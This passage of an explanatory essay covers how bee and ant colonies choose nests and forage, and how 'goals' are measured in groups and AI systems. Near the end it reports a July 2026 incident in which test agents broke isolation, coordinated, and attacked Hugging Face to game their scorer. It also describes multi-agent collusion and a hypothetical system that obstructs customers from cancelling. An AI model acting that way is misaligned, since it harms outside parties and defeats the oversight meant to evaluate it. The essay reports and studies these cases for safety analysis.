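Rock ants may also need less switching during a move because they can correct the result later. Franks, Hooper and colleagues found that colonies can sometimes change their target after a move has begun. In another experiment, summarised on BIO5's page for Anna Dornhaus, scouts kept surveying after the colony had settled, and colonies left an intact nest when they found one that was sufficiently better. A model that ends with the first move therefore overstates the harm from a wrong choice.

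### Evidence from survival and reproduction

Models can show that a setting would be useful, but evidence of selection has to come from the survival and reproduction of real colonies. Honeybee colonies die often enough for selection to act. Seeley followed wild colonies near Ithaca, New York, in the 1970s and found that only about a quarter of new colonies survived their first year, compared with nearly four fifths of established ones. These figures don't show how many colonies died because they chose a poor cavity.

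A colony's housing can affect its survival. In an experiment published in 2016, Carter Loftus, Michael Smith and Seeley kept some colonies in 42-litre hives and others in hives of up to 168 litres, and treated none of them against *Varroa*, a parasitic mite. Over two years, the colonies in small hives had fewer mites, less disease and better survival. They also swarmed more often, and swarming interrupts the raising of the brood that the mites need.

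The small hives were about the size of the 40-litre boxes that swarms preferred on Appledore Island, so the result doesn't contradict the bees' preference. But the result supports that preference only weakly, because the experimenters also took steps to prevent swarming in the large hives. A more direct test would put similar swarms in 15-litre and 40-litre cavities and count the survivors the next spring.

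The most direct evidence that selection acts on a collective rule comes from red harvester ants (*Pogonomyrmex barbatus*), which forage for seeds in the deserts of the American Southwest. Foragers lose water in dry air, and colonies get water from the seeds they eat. *Colony variation in the collective regulation of foraging by harvester ants* (Gordon, Guetz and colleagues, 2011) describes how foragers waiting in the nest go out at a rate that depends on how quickly others return with food.

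Small differences between workers can greatly affect such a system. If each returning forager prompts an average of 0.9 others to leave, one initial trip leads to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 trips in all. If she prompts 0.8, it leads to five. *Harvester Ant Colony Variation in Foraging Activity and Response to Humidity* (Gordon, Dektar and Pinter-Wollman, 2013) examines how wild colonies differ in this regulation. According to National Geographic's *How Anternet succeeds by showing restraint*, workers in some colonies are slightly but consistently less likely to respond to returning foragers when the air is dry, and on some days no ants leave the nest.

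It is hard to tell whether this restraint benefits a colony, because a colony can live for 25 years and produce daughter colonies for 20 of them. Deborah Gordon had been following one population since the 1980s, and genetic analysis had matched many of its colonies to their parent colonies. In *The rewards of restraint in the collective regulation of foraging by harvester ant colonies* (2013), she reported that colonies with more daughter colonies tended to forage less in dry conditions. Colonies that stayed in on many days lived as long as those that foraged more regularly.

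The study also found signs that offspring colonies tend to cut back foraging at similar times to their parents. A new harvester ant colony starts with a single queen who has flown from her parents' nest, so her workers can't have learned the habit from the old colony. However, Gordon described the trait only as possibly transmissible. The link with reproduction is a correlation. Damper soil, for example, might let a colony both forage less and reproduce more.

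Even so, this study comes closer than any of the house-hunting work to showing all the conditions for selection in one population. It also shows that the amount of food a colony collects, though convenient to measure, can be a misleading sign of success, because some of the most successful colonies collected among the least.

### Choosing the criterion afterwards

In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised the habit of explaining every trait as natural selection's solution to a problem. Their paper, *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, uses the example of spandrels, the tapering spaces between the arches that support a dome. The spandrels of a cathedral in Venice hold mosaics that fit them beautifully, but the spaces exist because a dome on arches necessarily creates them. Gould and Lewontin argued that some traits are by-products of this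 kind. They also complained that when one adaptive explanation failed, biologists simply looked for another.

Scout bees' dances do not seem to shorten simply as a by-product of fatigue, because foragers keep dancing for a good flower patch without any such decline. It is harder to rule out that the rock ant's second visit to a nest is a by-product, since simulated ants did about as well with one visit.

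The complaint that researchers replace failed explanations with new ones also applies to this field. Researchers first judged colonies by speed and accuracy, then by speed and value, and later added cohesion. They likewise explained turtle ants' winding trails as being robust and easy to follow.

Marshall and Reina reply that optimality theory doesn't assume that behaviour is optimal, and that when a prediction fails, the theory has to change. This is only a partial answer, because changing the theory after each failure is what Gould and Lewontin objected to. The revised theory also has to predict something that wasn't used to construct it.

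The change from accuracy to value partly passes this test. The honeybee stop-signal model led researchers to look for faster decisions when the options are better, and psychologists then found this effect in people, both in visual judgments and in choices between rewards. This supports value as a criterion for decisions in general, but it doesn't show that swarms decide faster between better options.

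*Speed-cohesion trade-offs in collective decision making in ants* describes experiments on 32 rock ant colonies that held accuracy constant and varied how urgently the colonies needed to move. If staying together matters but takes time, hurried colonies should split more often, and they did. But the same result would appear if splitting were just an unavoidable effect of haste, so the experiments show that speed trades off against cohesion, not that the ants strike the best balance.

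Other predictions have failed, such as the 2009 prediction that scouts would convert their rivals directly. Marshall and Reina also cite a 2021 study in which Chang and colleagues expected a colony of tree-dwelling ants with several nests to make its transport network efficient. Instead, the ants' choice of nests fitted a simple random walk.

A more recent result also fits poorly with the optimal sequential test, which takes much longer over hard choices than easy ones. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*, published in January 2026, varied how many features distinguished two nests, and which ones. This affected how accurately colonies chose but not how long they took, a pattern that would better fit a simple race to a quorum.

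Anna Dornhaus, who studies collective behaviour, told Scientific American that irrational choices might persist because evolution can't easily rebuild a brain, because the mistakes are rare or do little harm, or because they have some benefit that researchers have missed. Gould and Lewontin warned against assuming a hidden benefit without testing the other two explanations.

Researchers could reduce the problem by measuring what harms a colony before they decide what it should do. For example, how fast a swarm should choose between good sites depends on whether each hour of delay does a fixed amount of harm or carries a constant risk of losing everything. Records of how quickly exposed swarms use up their food and how often they die would help show which applies to bees, without relying on how the bees choose.

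### When the habitat changes

Selection can tune a rule only to conditions that past colonies faced, so the best setting for one habitat may work poorly in another, even for a task that looks the same.

*Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* used a general model of ants and slime moulds to show that the probability of choosing the best option depends on the strength of positive feedback, and that the best strength depends on the number of options. If a colony comes from a habitat where colonies usually find two nests, an experimenter who offers it six may therefore see it choose badly and conclude that its rule is poor.

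Much of the evidence on honeybee swarms comes from the northeastern United States, but *Apis mellifera* is not native to the Americas. European colonists brought it in the seventeenth century, and beekeepers have since moved colonies around and bred from those they preferred, often ones that swarmed less. *Varroa* mites reached the country only in the 1980s. A quorum that suited forests in Europe may still suit those in New York, but finding it in New York bees doesn't show that selection tuned it to the forests there.

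Comparing populations that have long lived in different habitats would be a better test. A researcher could collect rock ants from places where good crevices are plentiful and places where they are scarce, and raise new colonies from both under the same conditions. If selection adjusted the quorum, the two groups should still differ in it, in the direction the researcher predicted from how harmful delay is and how many nests are available in each place.

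## Whether the colony has a goal, and what this suggests about AI systems with many parts

Someone watching a honeybee swarm might say that it wants a dry, roomy cavity. This could be shorthand for what thousands of bees do, or the swarm could want a cavity as literally as a thirsty dog wants water. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several ways to tell the difference. A goal might be real if it helps to predict what the swarm does, if the swarm would act differently when its actions had different results, or if the swarm is organised the way an agent must be.

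### Predicting a system from its goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour, an approach he called the intentional stance. For example, we can predict many of a chess program's moves by assuming it wants to win, without knowing how it works.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number. They pick an outcome and work out how systems of every level of skill would behave if they pursued that outcome but were otherwise as random as possible. They then find the level of skill that best predicts the real system. The score measures how much better this prediction is than assuming that the system chooses at random. If a system faces two options and picks the better one with probability p, the score is

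ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

A mouse that moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. One that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that moves at random scores zero.

A group can score high even if each member scores close to zero. Suppose each scout independently favours the better of two nests 60% of the time. Each scout scores only 0.02, but the majority vote of 101 scouts is right 98% of the time and scores about 0.60. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that the system is pursuing the goal rather than acting at random. An observer would need to see about 150 decisions by single scouts for that evidence to reach odds of 20 to 1, but only about five decisions by the group.

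An observer could still detect the colony's goal from the scouts' individual judgements. One judgement from each of the 101 scouts would provide more evidence (101 × 0.02, or about 2.0) than the majority's single decision, which doesn't show how large the majority was. But an observer who tested only one or two scouts would probably miss the goal.

Real swarms also score well above zero. In Seeley and Buhrman's five-box trials, swarms chose correctly four times out of five, which gives a score of 0.83 out of a possible 1.61. If swarms actually choose the excellent box only half the time, the score is 0.22.

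A system can have a goal and still score low. In a simulation by MacDermott and colleagues, an agent crossed a small grid to reach a goal area. When they widened the area, the agent's score for reaching it fell, because more ways of moving would have reached it. A swarm surrounded by excellent cavities would likewise score low for choosing one of them, even if its scouts worked as carefully as ever.

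The score also can't show whether a swarm wants a roomy cavity for its own sake or to survive the winter. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a decision affects a later outcome only through an earlier one, it scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. If the choice of cavity affects survival only through the cavity's properties, the swarm scores at least as high for those properties as for survival.

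Assuming that a system has a goal can also predict its behavior well in one setting and badly in another. On the double bridge, assuming that the colony wants the short route works well if both branches open together, but badly if the short branch opens half an hour late. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score applies only to the conditions in which the observer measured it, and suggest that changing those conditions could distinguish true goals from false ones.

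### Changing what an action brings about

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

They illustrate the test with a mouse standing between two squares. Cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand one otherwise. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the mouse's steps take it the opposite way. If it steps right, it gets the cheese with probability

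0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If the mouse steps left, its probability of getting the cheese is 0.30. If an experimenter puts the cheese mostly on the left, or makes the ice reverse three quarters of the steps, stepping left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that learns this over repeated trials will switch to it. To find out whether the mouse cares about its position or only about cheese, the experimenter can arrange things so that its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. A mouse that only wants cheese will then stop responding to changes in the ice.

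A foraging colony passes a version of this test. When Seeley, Camazine and Sneyd swapped the syrup in their two feeders, the colony moved most of its foragers to the one that had become richer. A single forager passes only partly. She abandons her feeder if it gets bad enough, but she may carry on as before if only the other feeder improves. The colony therefore adapts to changes that most of its foragers have not experienced.

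The colony's goal may still be only to collect sweet syrup, whether or not the syrup helps it survive. If the richer syrup contained a slow, tasteless poison, foragers would presumably keep dancing for it.

A swarm choosing a home does worse on this test. Suppose every colony that moved into a 40-litre box starved and every colony that moved into a 15-litre box thrived. Scouts would still dance longer for the larger box, and swarms would still choose it. A scout is unlikely to live long enough to see whether her colony survives the winter, and a colony that starves can't use the result in a later choice.

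Kenton and colleagues use a thermostat to discuss the same problem. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. In the same way, natural selection would eventually favour colonies that preferred 15-litre boxes. On this view, the goal of surviving the winter belongs to swarms together with the selection on colonies that shaped them, and a single swarm has only a fixed preference for certain cavities.

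It is less clear whether the swarm pursues a roomy cavity in this sense. One swarm switched to the smaller box after Seeley and Buhrman made the larger one a worse home. But its scouts may just have applied their usual rule to a new measurement. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the result of their test depends on which variables the observer includes and how finely the observer divides the system.

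### One agent or many

Christian List, who helped model the honeybee swarm, wrote *Group Agency* (2011) with the philosopher Philip Pettit. They hold that an agent needs states that represent how things are, states that motivate it, and the ability to act on both. In their view, a group can be an agent in its own right if it is organised to form such states and keep them reasonably consistent.

It is difficult for a group to be consistent because its majority judgments can contradict each other even when no member's judgments do. Suppose three people inspect a cavity, and all agree that it is acceptable only if it is roomy and has a small entrance.

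| Inspector | Roomy? | Small entrance? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

For each condition, a majority thinks the cavity meets it, but a majority also thinks the cavity is unacceptable. To avoid this inconsistency, the group could vote only on the two conditions and work out the conclusion from the results. It would then accept a cavity that two of its three members reject. List and Pettit see this as a reason to treat the judgement as the group's own, because no one can infer it from what most members think about the same question.

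A swarm avoids the contradiction by combining only the scouts' overall ratings, so it has no separate judgment about entrance size that could conflict with its choice. The numbers of dancers and visitors represent how good each site is, and the swarm acts on them. It can also correct itself, as when one swarm settled again after a failed departure and then reached its new home. But the dances that represent a site's quality also recruit bees to it, so the swarm has no separate state that represents what it wants. By List and Pettit's standard, it is at best a very simple agent. A single scout has a stronger claim to being an agent, since she remembers where a site is, flies back to it and can stop supporting it if it gets worse. But her goal is narrower than what the swarm achieves, because she promotes the site she has found without trying to find out which site is best.

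Kenton and colleagues' procedure can't always distinguish one agent from several with the same goal. When they apply it to a robot that helps a person achieve the person's goal, it wrongly assigns the robot's and the person's decisions to a single agent. The same error could occur with a swarm, because almost all the bees depend on the same choice of home.

### What active inference adds

Active inference is a theory in which an animal forms beliefs about the world and acts to bring about the observations it prefers. *Active Inferants* (Friedman, Tschantz and colleagues, 2021) presented the first model to apply the theory to insect behaviour. It simulated colonies of 10 to 70 foragers in a T-shaped maze, where the food moved from one arm to the other every 500 steps. Each ant could detect scent only in her own square and the eight around it, and she preferred squares with more scent. If she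 found food, she laid a scent trail on the way home.

Colonies of every size found the food. When the ants strongly preferred scent, the trail settled on one arm and gradually moved to the other after the food did. This didn't happen when they had no preference. Friedman and colleagues showed representative runs and did not vary the settings widely, so they drew no general conclusions about how well such colonies perform.

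The ants in this model follow scent and do not seek food. Finding food only makes an ant turn back and start marking her route. The colony still collects food, so someone who examined a single ant's preferences would get the colony's apparent goal wrong.

But only the ants make inferences in this model, so it doesn't show that the colony has beliefs or preferences of its own. Friedman and colleagues use active inference as a modelling tool and do not claim that real ants work this way. Each simulated ant plans only one step ahead and senses the nearby scent without bias, so she seems in effect to walk at random with a pull towards stronger scent. A simpler model with that rule should produce much the same trails. The advantage of active inference is that researchers can add memory, learning or other senses within the same framework. They will learn more about real ants from it if one of those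 additions predicts something that simpler models don't.

*The Bayesian superorganism* compares a colony's exploring ants to a statistical method that samples an unknown space and records where it has been. If the ants' scent marks serve as that record, removing them should make exploration less efficient. To test this, researchers released 36 rock ants from three colonies one at a time, for 45 minutes each. They cleaned the arena between ants in half the trials and left the marks in place in the rest. Ants avoided their nestmates' marks, which made the colony's exploration more efficient.

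The researchers measured efficiency by how quickly each group's paths came to match the combined paths of all 36 ants. They chose this standard because an arena that looks uniform to a person may not be uniform to an ant. The experiment therefore shows how quickly colonies explore the places ants tend to visit, but not whether those are the best places to explore.

### From colonies to AI systems

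Many AI systems now combine several models with tools and stored memories. The insect cases show that testing these components one at a time can miss a goal that the whole system pursues. Kenton and colleagues give an example from machine learning called actor-critic. One component, the critic, predicts the reward for each possible action, and another, the actor, picks the action with the highest prediction.

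Suppose the critic correctly predicts a reward of 3 for one action and 7 for another. The critic's only aim is accuracy, so it does equally well whichever action the actor picks. The actor's only aim is to pick the action with the highest predicted reward, and it does not respond directly to how its actions affect the world. Yet together they choose the action that brings a reward of 7, and they would switch if the rewards changed enough to favor the other action. Kenton and colleagues show that an apparently reasonable diagram of the two components leads to the false conclusion that the system is not trying to influence its reward. An analyst who treats the two as a single agent can identify that goal.

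In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) studied groups of 24 to 200 language-model agents. In each round, two agents each chose a name from a shared list and earned a reward if their choices matched. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds. The groups settled on a single name without central direction, much as ants settle on one of two equal branches. Some groups also favoured particular names even though their agents showed no such preference when tested alone. This is good evidence that testing agents separately is not enough, but a shared convention is not a goal. To show that a group had a goal, the experimenters would have to change what the convention achieved and see whether the group adapted.

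The parts of an ant or bee colony serve a common end because natural selection acted on whole colonies. Something else would have to make the parts of an AI system serve a common end, so the insect cases don't show that every system with many parts has a goal.

Joint training is the most direct way an AI system with many parts could acquire a goal. If developers reward all the components for what the system achieves, training will adjust each component to serve that result, even if the component's own task looks harmless. Kenton and colleagues point out that a trained model usually stops adapting once training ends, so the test for a goal may have to include retraining. A system that stores memories could also adapt after release, as a foraging colony does.

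Selection among deployed systems could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Suppose a company tries many combinations of models, instructions and tools, then keeps and copies only the tenth that retain the most subscribers. If one combination in a thousand makes it hard for customers to cancel, and this always puts it in the top tenth, all the company's systems could be of this kind after three rounds. With weekly rounds, this would take less than a month, far less time than selection would need to change a population of colonies.

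A designer can also give a system a goal directly, by dividing a task among components and correcting them when the result is wrong. As with the thermostat, part of the goal then belongs to the designer. If nobody trains, selects or designs the whole system, as when agents from unrelated companies meet in a market, there is much less reason to expect a common goal.

A group of AI agents can do harm without having a goal that its members lack. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes miscoordination, in which agents with compatible aims fail to work together, from conflict between agents with different aims and from collusion, in which agents cooperate when they shouldn't. None of these requires such a goal. The report also lists seven factors that increase the risk, including selection pressures and emergent agency, meaning the appearance of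 new goals or abilities in a group.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that very general abilities could first appear in groups of agents with complementary skills, so developers can't rely only on making each agent safe. They propose confining agents to controlled markets where overseers can audit transactions and track each agent's reputation. This would be useful whether or not the group had a goal of its own, because overseers could intervene based on what the agents did together. Like most proposals for networks of agents, it still needs testing at scale.

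Language-model agents differ from insects mainly in that each agent already pursues goals of its own. A scout only inspects a site and advertises it, whereas a language-model agent can take an instruction, make a plan and persuade other agents to help. A group of such agents may therefore do something harmful because many of them had the same goal to begin with. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes.

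### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

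At the height of the attack, the 700 agents made up the vast majority of those using the message board, and many others had been active at different times. The figures therefore don't mean that 700 agents agreed to take part and 500 refused.

The agents mainly wanted to pass their test. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to trick the automated scorer. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, adds that some joined to find solutions to particular tasks or to get shared resources, and that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The investigators based this on the agents' written reasoning, but there was so much of it that they relied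 heavily on AI tools that were often unreliable.

The group had more central direction than a swarm. One agent divided the work into projects and, while active, sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Other agents passed its assignments on, and of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with the first agent. The agents also developed conventions for claiming a task, vetoing an action or telling others to stop.

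The clearest sign of a group goal is that some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for what they called the "collective", much as a worker insect gives up her own reproduction to help her colony. But some of these agents believed they had already disqualified themselves, so they may have thought they had little to lose. Others could have expected to benefit from what the group learned.

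The agents' behaviour did depend on what they thought it would achieve. They could produce a correct answer to any of their tasks within hours, but they kept working for days because they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had found it. An experimenter could test this by telling a new group, in a secure simulation, that there was no such check. If the joint projects stopped, that would show the agents were pursuing a passing score, but not whether the goal belonged to the group or to each agent separately.

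Individual goals explain most of what METR found. A swarm's preference for the best site is hard to see in a single scout, but an investigator could learn what these agents were trying to do by reading one agent's reasoning. METR also found that the agents together reached milestones none could have reached alone, so testing them separately would have missed what the group could do.

Training might still have favoured cooperation. Greenblatt notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. Most of the agents in the attack ran on the same internal model. If training rewarded runs that had benefited from other agents' help, it could have made later copies of the model more cooperative, even if each run earned its reward separately. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine whether copies of a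 model colluded and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. The answers would help show whether the agents merely had the same goal or training had shaped them to act as a group.

### Doubts about measuring goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement describes how well a system fits the observer's model of it and does not reveal a goal inside the system.

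The same behaviour can fit many goals. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Likewise, a swarm that chooses a 40-litre box might want the largest box, any box of more than 20 litres, or one that takes a scout a long time to walk around. Experiments can rule out some of these goals, but others will always fit the results.

Groups create a further difficulty. If two mice compete for cheese and one sees the other walk away from it, she must work out whether her rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Her best choice depends on her rival's reasoning, which may depend on hers. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculations needed grow exponentially with the number of decisions. An observer can avoid these calculations by treating the group as one agent, but that assumes the group is one agent, which is what the observer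 wanted to find out.

Examining a system's internal workings may not reveal its goal either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's internal settings which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that systems can pursue the same goal in so many different ways that the goal can't be recognised from their internal workings. The experiment is weak evidence for such a broad claim, because a different method of analysis might have succeeded, as they partly acknowledge. But the claim fits what is known about insects, since bee and ant colonies both settle on good nests without all sharing a single internal mechanism.

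Their opponents accept part of this argument. MacDermott and colleagues say their score measures how much evidence a chosen set of variables provides about a goal, and Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision depends on the observer's choice of variables. But depending on the observer's choices doesn't make a result arbitrary, because two observers who agree on the variables and on what to change should get the same result.

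Rajcic and Søgaard recommend simulating many agents in realistic conditions and watching how their behaviour develops without assuming that they have goals. They admit that such simulations may become outdated as people find new uses for AI agents. A simulation could also include the causal test. In the subscription example, an experimenter could remove the component that makes it hard to cancel and let the company's usual cycle of testing and copying continue. If other components began to obstruct customers in new ways without anyone asking them to, there would be good reason to say that the system, together with the process that selects it, was pursuing subscriptions. If customers could leave more easily afterwards, the obstruction was probably a side effect of one component.
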